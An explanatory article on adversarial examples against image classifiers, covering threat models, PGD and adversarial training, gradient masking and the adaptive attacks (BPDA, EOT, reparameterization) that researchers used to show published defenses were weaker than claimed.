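# Tuned adversarial training and adaptive attacks as tests of robustness claims

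## What does a defense against adversarial examples claim, and how is the claim tested?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are photographs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the image classifier GoogLeNet mislabel a picture by changing each colour value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference between the two versions.

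Researchers have been proposing defenses ever since, mostly new ways to train a classifier or to clean up its inputs. A paper that proposes a defense usually reports the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Many of these numbers were far too high. In early 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most defense papers quickly turn out to be incorrect.

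### The terms of the claim

A robustness claim needs a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, how much they may change it, and what they know. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog. If a paper claims robustness to one kind of change, an attack that uses another kind may be interesting, but it doesn't refute that claim.

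For images the limit is usually a distance. Take an image as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, and let δ be the list of changes the attacker makes to them. Two measures of δ dominate the literature:

- The ℓ∞ limit caps the largest single change: |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.
- The ℓ2 limit caps the overall length of the change: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Researchers usually test defenses on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with 10,000 of the photographs reserved for testing. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. A common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which lets an attacker change every value by about 2/255 or a single value by half the full range.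 In November 2026, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, still ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Real attackers need not stay within such limits. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited", but defend it on the grounds that it is precise enough to test and that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Precision matters most when checking whether a paper's claim is true.

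Most serious claims of robustness concern white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and its defense. A defense that stops only attackers who don't know about it offers very little protection. This standard follows Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography under which designers assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key.

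Two scores then describe a model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a given attack. The second means little without the first. A model that calls every CIFAR-10 picture a truck has a robust accuracy of 10%, and no attack can lower it, because its clean accuracy is also 10%. (Some papers report the attack success rate instead, which counts only inputs that the model got right to begin with, so the two figures don't add up to 100.)

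### Why small changes can do so much

A linear model shows the effect with nothing hidden. Suppose a two-class model computes a score s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b from the colour values and picks the first class when s is positive. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε wants to push s down. The best move is to lower every value that has a positive weight by ε and raise every value that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

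ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

and no permitted change can do more. Now put in CIFAR-10 numbers. With 3,072 inputs, weights that average 0.01 in size and ε = 8/255, the drop is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Any image whose score was below that can change class, though no pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size would barely matter. If a coin flip decides the direction for each colour value, the pushes mostly cancel, and with equal weights the score typically moves by about 0.02.

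Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that, in general, the total effect of a perturbation grows with the number of pixels even when the budget per pixel stays fixed. They also showed this on a real task, using a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a clean accuracy of 98.4%. At ε = 0.25, a large budget that still leaves the digits readable, its robust accuracy was 1%.

The linear case proves that adversarial examples need no unusual cause, but it doesn't fully explain them in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports experiments in which an image and its adversarial version fell in different linear pieces of the network, and the network's function bent more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. An attacker can calculate the best possible change to an input directly for a linear model, but has to search for it when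 attacking a deep network.

### Searching for the worst change, and training against it

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the model puts less probability on the correct class. The attack starts from a random change δ within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. It moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction, clips any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats:

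δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε).

Only the sign of the gradient matters, because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each colour value separately and the attacker loses nothing by changing each one as much as the limit allows. A second clip keeps the colour values between 0 and 1. After a set number of steps, the attacker checks whether the model errs and, if it doesn't, can start again from another random point. The older fast gradient sign method takes just one such step, of size ε, from the unaltered image.

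Adversarial training turns this attack into a defense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem over the model's weights θ:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer then chooses weights that minimize the resulting loss. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images, replaces the images with the altered versions, and updates the weights to classify those correctly. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The seven extra gradient computations per update mean that this method takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

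PGD is not guaranteed to find the true inner maximum, so a low training loss does not rule out a permitted change to a training image that would greatly increase the loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes adversarial training as optimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had experimental reason to think this bound was fairly tight. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, and the losses it reached were all close together, with no outliers. From this they reasonably conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated, much worse points could still exist.

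In their own CIFAR-10 results, the model's robust accuracy varied with the attack. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty.

### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

The model was the same for all three scores, and so was its true robust accuracy at 8/255, which is the share of test images for which no permitted change causes an error. An attack tries only some of the permitted changes. If one of them causes an error, the image is not robust, but if none does, an untried change might still cause one. Any attack that stays within the budget therefore gives a figure at or above the true one.

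Robustness is unlike most things that machine-learning researchers measure. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The average loss on held-out test data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, so it can be too high or too low, and more data brings it closer to the true value. The loss under a particular attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss, and more test images don't reduce this error. A high robustness score may therefore reflect a strong defense or a weak attack, and researchers can't determine which from the score alone.

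For small networks, the error can be measured. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) recasts the attacker's problem so that a solver, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. On one network for handwritten digits, at ε = 0.4, 60.78% of test images were still classified correctly under PGD, but the exact figure was 51.02%, so PGD had missed a real adversarial example for nearly one test image in ten. The gap was much smaller on a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, where PGD gave 23.48% and the true value was between 22.40% and 22.71% (the solver ran out of time on a few images). Both networks were built for verification, and neither was designed to fool PGD. The exact problem is NP-hard, which in practice rules out this method for the larger networks that most defense papers use.

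Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) state in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a critic needs to demonstrate only one way around a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Failed attacks don't prove the defender's claim, because the next one may work. They can make the claim more believable, depending on how hard the attackers tried and how well they understood the defense.

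If a paper reports a robust accuracy of 60%, "one successful attack" means an attack method that brings the score clearly below 60% when run over the whole test set within the stated budget. One more misclassified image does not refute the claim, because the figure already counts 40% of images as failures. Jung and Szyller make this point about such aggregate figures.

It also matters how testers combine several attacks. Imagine ten images that the model normally gets right. One attack breaks images 1 to 4 and another breaks images 3 to 6. Each leaves a robust accuracy of 60%, and a paper that reports the stronger of the two will print 60%. But an attacker can try both on every image, and only four of the ten survive that. The right procedure counts an image as robust only if it withstands every attack, and then takes the average:

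robust accuracy = average over images of [ 1 if the model is right under every attack, otherwise 0 ].

Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-example count, but note that it is often close to the result of the single best attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks and found models for which this was true and models for which it was not. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the attacks individually left robust accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%, and together they left 44.04%, so combining them hardly mattered. Another defended model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but the best attack left 20.44%, and all four together left 18.50%. One of the four failed on every example, so anyone who used it alone would have measured a robust accuracy of 79.28%, the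 same as the model's clean accuracy.

Adversarial training is still the strongest empirical defense, according to *Contract And Conquer* (2026). The evidence for any empirical defense is that the attacks tried against it have failed. A certified defense comes with a proof, for particular inputs, that no change within the budget alters the prediction. These proofs give a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy, but Melis and colleagues note that training for them often lowers clean accuracy.

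### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a paper proposes a new defense, reports robust accuracy ten points higher than that of plain adversarial training, and attributes the gain to its new idea. That claim can be wrong in two separate ways.

A defense may seem robust only because the attack used to test it was too weak. Its measured robustness is then far above the true figure, as with the model whose measured robustness fell from 52.4% to 18.50% under a stronger attack. Often the defense itself weakens the attack, for instance through gradient masking, which makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Testing the defense properly requires a better attack, preferably an adaptive one designed specifically for the finished defense.

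Or the robustness may be real and owe nothing to the new idea, because the method it beat was badly run. The standard case is TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and altered inputs. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 56.6%. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a model with plain PGD adversarial training and got 48.6% at the end of the run, which makes TRADES look eight points better. But the plain method had peaked earlier and then declined, an effect they named robust overfitting. The best saved copy from that same run scored 56.8%. (Both the 56.6% and the 56.8% come from picking the saved copy that did best on the test set, so both are a little flattering.)

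A stronger attack would not have exposed this second error, because both models resist the attack about equally well. Finding the error requires putting as much effort into tuning the old method as the inventors of the new one put into tuning theirs.

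## How can a defense look robust when it is not?

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so gradient masking defeats them. PGD stalls or moves in useless directions, which raises the measured robust accuracy even though the model is as easy to fool as before. Researchers first identified this problem in a defense whose failure can be worked through by hand.

### Two early warnings

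Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that their method, defensive distillation, cut an attack's success on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. The defender trains one network on ordinary labels and then trains a second network on the first one's probabilities. Both use a modified last step. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

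pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …).

The temperature T is normally 1. The defender raises it for training, to as much as 100, and sets it back to 1 afterwards.

That reset stopped the attack. To put a high probability on one class at T = 100, the second network has to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual. When T returns to 1, these logits push the top probability so close to 1 that the gradient disappears. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. If the logits of two classes would normally differ by 10, that probability is about 0.00005. With a gap of 1,000, it is about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Papernot and colleagues had noticed that their gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰ and offered this as the explanation for the gain in robustness.

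Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the average total size of the logits had grown from 5.8 to 482. To correct for this, they divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so the attack still targets the same classifier. With two other small changes, the attack pushed 96.4% of handwritten digits into a wrong class of the attacker's choice, altering about 36 pixels per image. It succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, but they had tuned it for distilled ones, so the difference doesn't prove that distillation makes a network easier to attack. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they introduced three more attacks that succeeded every time on both kinds of network. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers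 can evade the original defense and proposes a revised version.

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. One was a second neural network that read the classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of harmless images. Carlini and Wagner then merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with an extra class, "adversarial", and attacked that function as if it were an ordinary network. The resulting images fooled both the classifier and the detector, with changes still too small to see.

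Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against attacks of this kind, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The hardest one to beat ran the network many times with random neurons switched off and flagged any image whose predictions varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed because they had chosen a poor loss function, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Their second attack summed the loss over many random versions of the network and got past the same detector 98% of the time.

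### Three ways to break a gradient, and three repairs

The term gradient masking comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which also describes a way around it. An attacker can send images to the target model, train a substitute model on its answers, and use the substitute's gradients in place of the target's. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another. With 800 queries and a large perturbation budget of 0.3, this attack reduced the robust accuracy of digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to about 4% and 11%. The attack didn't use either target's gradients, so hiding them could not have helped.

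Some models learn to mask their gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from the defense's design. They found three forms of it and developed a way to overcome each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a non-differentiable step. Suppose a defense rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Both 0.62 and 0.621 become 0.6, so the slope of the rounding step is zero. PGD calculates its gradient by multiplying the slopes of successive steps, so that gradient is also zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. But adversarial examples still exist. With the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031, an attacker can raise 0.62 to 0.651, which rounds to 0.7. The classifier then receives a change of 0.1, about three times the budget.

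The repair is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Write the defended model as f(g(x)), where g is the rounding step and f is the classifier. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker pretends that its slope is 1:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x).

Each attack step runs the image through the real defense, including the rounding, to get the prediction and the loss. On the backward pass, the attack sends the gradient through g unchanged. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of JPEG compression, which also rounds and whose output looks nearly the same as its input. If the broken step's output is not close to its input, the attacker replaces the step on the backward pass with any smooth function that approximates it.

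The real defense has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective on one defense and useless on another. BPDA also needs more steps because each gradient is slightly inaccurate.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that make random choices each time they run, such as resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random choice can be wrong for the next. The repair, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), attacks the average. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from k samples:

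∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · (∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(t_k(x))).

For example, suppose that the average gradient for one colour value is 1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which is right in a single sample 58% of the time. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.5, and the sign is then right 98% of the time.

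**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long loop before it classifies, for example to "purify" the image. The gradient through a loop is a product with one factor per step. If each of 200 steps multiplies it by 0.9, less than a billionth is left; if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows nearly 200 million times. Here the attacker can change variables. Let g be the purifying loop, and find a smooth function h whose outputs g leaves alone:

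x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

The attacker then searches over z instead of x, a technique called reparameterization. The loop leaves each image h(z) unchanged, so the defended model f(g(h(z))) equals f(h(z)), and the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

### Nine defenses from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They kept the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, excluding two papers with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. They attacked each defense within the threat model of its own paper, so that the attacks tested the robustness claimed there.

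Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack. Where a paper also combined its idea with adversarial training, the figure is for the idea alone. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that is much harder to classify.

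| Defense | What it does | Gradient problem | Data and budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of 0s and 1s | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by distance to their neighbours | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005* | 0% |
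| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards likelier ones | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated lookalike | Vanishing | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005* | 55% |
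| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on another model's adversarial examples as well | None found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

*Scaled by the number of pixels.

The paper that introduced random resizing tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. The paper dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) needs only a random sample of patterns at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0%.

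Including local intrinsic dimensionality here is slightly unfair, since its inventors proposed it for studying adversarial examples, not as a defense. Their own attempts to evade it failed completely. Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector without targeting it, by making images that the classifier misread with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

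Defense-GAN was only partly broken. It searches the images that a generator network G can produce for the one most like the input, and classifies that image instead. Reparameterization is well suited to attacking it, because the attacker can look for a z such that G(z) is close to the original picture but the classifier gets it wrong. Such images exist, and they required only moderately larger changes to the original than fooling an undefended network does. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, but the real search is imperfect and alters them, which often undoes the attack. BPDA succeeded 45% of the time against the actual system. BPDA was also the attack that broke PixelDefend, so in this study reparameterization defeated only an idealized version of one defense.

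Two defenses did not obfuscate gradients. Cascade adversarial training kept only 15% accuracy under attack, but its inventors had used a strong attack and reported a similarly low figure, so their claim needed no correction. Mądry and colleagues' standard adversarial training kept 47%, in line with their claim. Croce and Hein's four attacks later reduced that only to 44.04%.

One of the seven results came from testing an incorrect version of the defense. Stochastic activation pruning averages its predictions over many random runs, and Carlini had left out the averaging when he rebuilt it. He and Guneet Dhillon, the defense's lead inventor, corrected the mistake in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). They found that the 2018 attack fails on the correct version. Even after 10,000 steps, it reached its chosen class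 on fewer than half the images. Adversarial examples made for the undefended network did better, at 70%. So they used BPDA again, taking the gradient from the undefended network while keeping the real defense in the forward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The 2018 verdict was right, but the published attack hadn't established it. They found the mistake only because both teams had released their code.

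### Thermometer encoding, from 80% to 30%

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) made the most impressive claim of the seven, a robust accuracy of 79.16% on CIFAR-10, where the best earlier figure was 50%. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks, and thermometer encoding was an attempt to break that linearity at the input.

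It replaces each colour value x with a row of l digits, like the column of a thermometer:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise.

With ten levels, 0.62 becomes 1111110000, while 0.589, which is within the usual perturbation budget around 0.62, becomes 1111100000. Between these two values, the code changes only when x crosses 0.6, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes the method as essentially rounding, with a more elaborate code that was meant to break gradient descent.

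Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary PGD would not work on encoded inputs, so they built an attack for them. With the encoding alone, the model kept 50% accuracy under this attack. When they also used the attack for adversarial training, accuracy rose to about 80%.

In the defense's own tests, adversarial examples made on a different model, one with ordinary adversarial training, reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%. Its true robust accuracy therefore could not be above 67%. These examples were made without access to that model's weights, yet they reduced its accuracy more than the white-box attack did, which makes sense only if the white-box attack was failing.

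Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard steps with ramps on the backward pass:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

For x = 0.62, this gives 0.52, 0.42, 0.32, 0.22, 0.12, 0.02 and then four zeros. Rounding every positive entry up to 1 recovers the original code. (The paper describes this step as rounding down, which would turn every entry into zero.) The first six entries now have a slope of 1, so the gradient with respect to x is the sum of the gradients with respect to those six entries, and PGD can follow it.

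Without adversarial training, the encoded model's accuracy under attack was 1% at a budget of 0.015, half the usual one, and 0% at 0.031. With adversarial training, it was 30%. The same architecture with adversarial training and no encoding keeps close to 50%, so the model's robustness came from the adversarial training, and the encoding reduced it. Adversarial training is only as effective as the attack used to generate its training examples, and this model was trained against a weak one.

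### Five warning signs

The 67% result is an example of a more general check. Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of behaviour that suggest masked gradients. In each, an attack that ought to be stronger turns out weaker:

1. **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An attack that takes many small steps and corrects its course should find a higher loss than one that takes a single big step. If it doesn't, it has probably got stuck.
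2. **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and more.
3. **An attack with no limit leaves some accuracy.** Such an attacker can swap in a different picture, so robust accuracy should be 0%.
4. **Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** Random changes are a very inefficient way to fool a network. If 100,000 random tries succeed where the gradient attack failed, the gradient isn't helping.
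5. **A larger budget doesn't lower robust accuracy.** Every change that the smaller budget allowed is still available.

These checks take little effort and catch errors. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports an iterative attack that left one network with 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255, which is enough to turn a black pixel white. The paper rightly concludes that the attack was failing and sets out to develop a better one. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) identifies gradient masking in two earlier defenses because attacks that use no gradients beat AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of four attacks, which relies mostly on gradients.

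Researchers go wrong when they treat the absence of all five signs as proof that gradients are fine. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs may not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) supplied a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights and learns during training how much to add. In its inventors' own tests, it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without it on 100 ImageNet classes. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, the plain network kept 50.94% accuracy and the noisy one 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 samples of the noise (EOT), the noisy network kept only 44.50%, more than six points below the plain one. They found the same reversal on a vision transformer,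 which kept 27.24% without the noise, 31.07% with it, and 25.90% with it under EOT.

A likely reason is that this noise makes the gradient less accurate but still useful to an attacker. Ten-step attacks still beat one-step attacks, white-box attacks still beat black-box ones, and a larger perturbation budget still makes attacks more successful. All five signs compare one attack with another or with an obvious limit, so they can detect a badly broken gradient but not that every gradient attack is somewhat weaker than it should be.

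People still treat the weakness of transferred attacks as evidence against gradient masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, does so while leaving a full adaptive evaluation to future work. That evidence rules out little beyond the crudest kind of masking.

### Checking the attack instead of the defense

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test whether an attack can find an adversarial example that is known to exist. They take a test image and keep every layer of the defended network except the last. They then pick random points around the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and some right at its edge, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. The clean image belongs to the inner group, so every edge point they picked is an adversarial example for the new network,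 which is otherwise almost the same as the original. They run the defense paper's own attack on this network, and also try the same number of random guesses to make sure that the task isn't too easy.

The original attacks failed this test for eleven of thirteen published defenses. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. A failed test shows that the evaluation gives no reason to believe the defense is robust, but it doesn't prove that the defense is weak. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) had taken a more passive approach, using six indicators to detect problems in a gradient attack's search as it runs.

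The planted-example test would have helped with "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defense that drew a lot of attention in 2024. The defense feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several of its layers, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 61.8%. Its gradients also seemed healthy. If an attacker started from a blank image and changed it without limit to make the network predict "cat", something like a cat appeared, which is roughly the opposite of the third warning sign.

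Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the original attack on planted adversarial examples, and it found them only 60% of the time. They then plotted the loss around an image and found that it was very spiky, but much smoother when they held the randomness fixed. They built a stronger attack from known techniques. PGD with 500 steps left 54.0% accuracy. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that version and used the resulting images against the real model, which left 32.6%. Adding EOT lowered accuracy to 27.5%, and more steps, more samples and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. They used only 100 test images, so each figure could be off by a few points, but that is small compared with a fall of fifty points.

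Like the 2018 study, this one needed a correction. The first version of the attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Some changes were ten times larger than the defense allowed, so they didn't count against its claim. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a program independent of the attack.

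*Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, lists gradient masking as an unsettled problem, with no single procedure that covers deterministic models, randomized models and newer kinds of system. The mistake also occurs in privacy research, where some attacks use a model's gradients to reconstruct the images it was trained on. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers had been building defenses that alter those gradients and testing them with fixed attacks. Some of these defenses seemed to be exceptions to a general pattern in which models that leak less are easier to fool with adversarial examples. Under adapted attacks, they fitted the pattern much better.

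## How is an attack adapted to a particular defense?

By 2020, nearly everyone who proposed a defense also tested it with an attack they called adaptive. Often they reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, with little thought about the new one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) built an attack for each of thirteen published defenses and got past all of them. They relied almost entirely on existing tools, such as BPDA and EOT, which earlier testers hadn't fitted to each defense.

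The thirteen defenses had all appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, and each clearly illustrated an idea. When two defenses used the same idea, Tramèr and colleagues kept one. They published a result for every defense they picked, so they didn't leave out any that withstood attack. Before publication, they contacted the inventors of all thirteen, and twelve groups confirmed that the attacks worked. The other never replied.

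### The procedure

Attack papers usually present only the attack that worked in the end. Tramèr and colleagues also wrote down their first guesses and their failed attempts, so a reader can follow the method:

1. Read the paper, and then the code, for reasons why the original test may have been too weak.
2. Write the simplest loss that should lead PGD to an adversarial example.
3. Run the attack and, if it fails, find out what stopped it.
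4. Change the loss or the search method to suit, and try again.

Reading the code for a detector called "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" revealed a flaw in the attack used to test it. The detector's inventors had attacked it with two standard losses that normally give results within a few points of each other, but one attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other more than 32%. The gap arose because their version of PGD left out the sign function and moved by the raw gradient. With the usual loss, that gradient can be as large as 1 when the classifier is unsure and smaller than 0.00001 when it is confident, so the attack barely moved on the images that the classifier was surest of.

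Tramèr and colleagues treated simplicity as their most important rule. Each of their attacks began as plain gradient ascent on one loss, and they added a part only when the plain version failed. A simple attack can fail for only a few reasons, and the attacker can check them. The inventors of this detector had instead summed four loss terms, and if an attack using such a sum fails, any of the four could be at fault.

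The attack that beat it has no combined loss at all. The detector rejects an image if random noise changes the prediction, which happens close to the boundary between two classes, or if PGD needs too many steps to change it, which happens far from the boundary. An attacker therefore needs an image at a moderate distance. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial example x′ that the classifier misread with high confidence, and searched the straight line between it and the original image x:

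x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x.

The attack moved a point towards the original if it was too far from the boundary and back away if it was too close, halving the interval each time. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial examples.

### Ensemble diversity, from 48% to 0%

One of the thirteen fell to little more than better settings. The defense in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) trains several networks together and averages their predictions. Because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, the training loss rewards the networks for disagreeing about the wrong classes:

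loss = (sum of the networks' usual losses) − α · (entropy of the average prediction) − β · (squared volume spanned by the networks' wrong-class predictions).

The entropy is larger when the average prediction spreads probability over more classes. The volume is larger when the networks' wrong-class predictions point in different directions. Suppose three networks all recognise a cat, but their second choices are dog, frog and truck. A change that pushes the first network towards "dog" is then meant to have little effect on the other two. The volume leaves out the correct class, so the networks can differ in their second choices and still all be right.

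The reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% at a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual budget. Nothing in the design should mask gradients, because the trained defense is a set of ordinary networks, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks in the original evaluation were at fault. It also seemed odd that the ensemble had scored 30.4% at a budget of 0.02 while a leading adversarially trained model scored only 27.8%, and that PGD had been less effective than a nearly identical attack that starts from the original image instead of a random point.

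Both attacks had taken ten steps of ε/10, which add up to exactly ε. An attack that starts from the original image can therefore move a colour value to the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction. An attack that starts from a random point may begin with the value near the wrong edge, and ten steps then bring it only about as far as its original value. The paper's evaluation included many other attacks, but several were closely related to PGD and used the same ten steps, so they failed for the same reason.

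Tramèr and colleagues then changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the images left | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps did not change the result, so the attack had converged by then. Adjusting only the step size and the number of steps eliminated nearly four-fifths of the claimed accuracy.

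The remaining images needed a different attack from PGD. The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from an image far outside the budget that the model already gets wrong, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. It is a sensible second attack because it doesn't get stuck in the same places as PGD. Here, PGD generated the starting images with a budget of 0.15, fifteen times the permitted one.

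### When PGD cannot follow the loss

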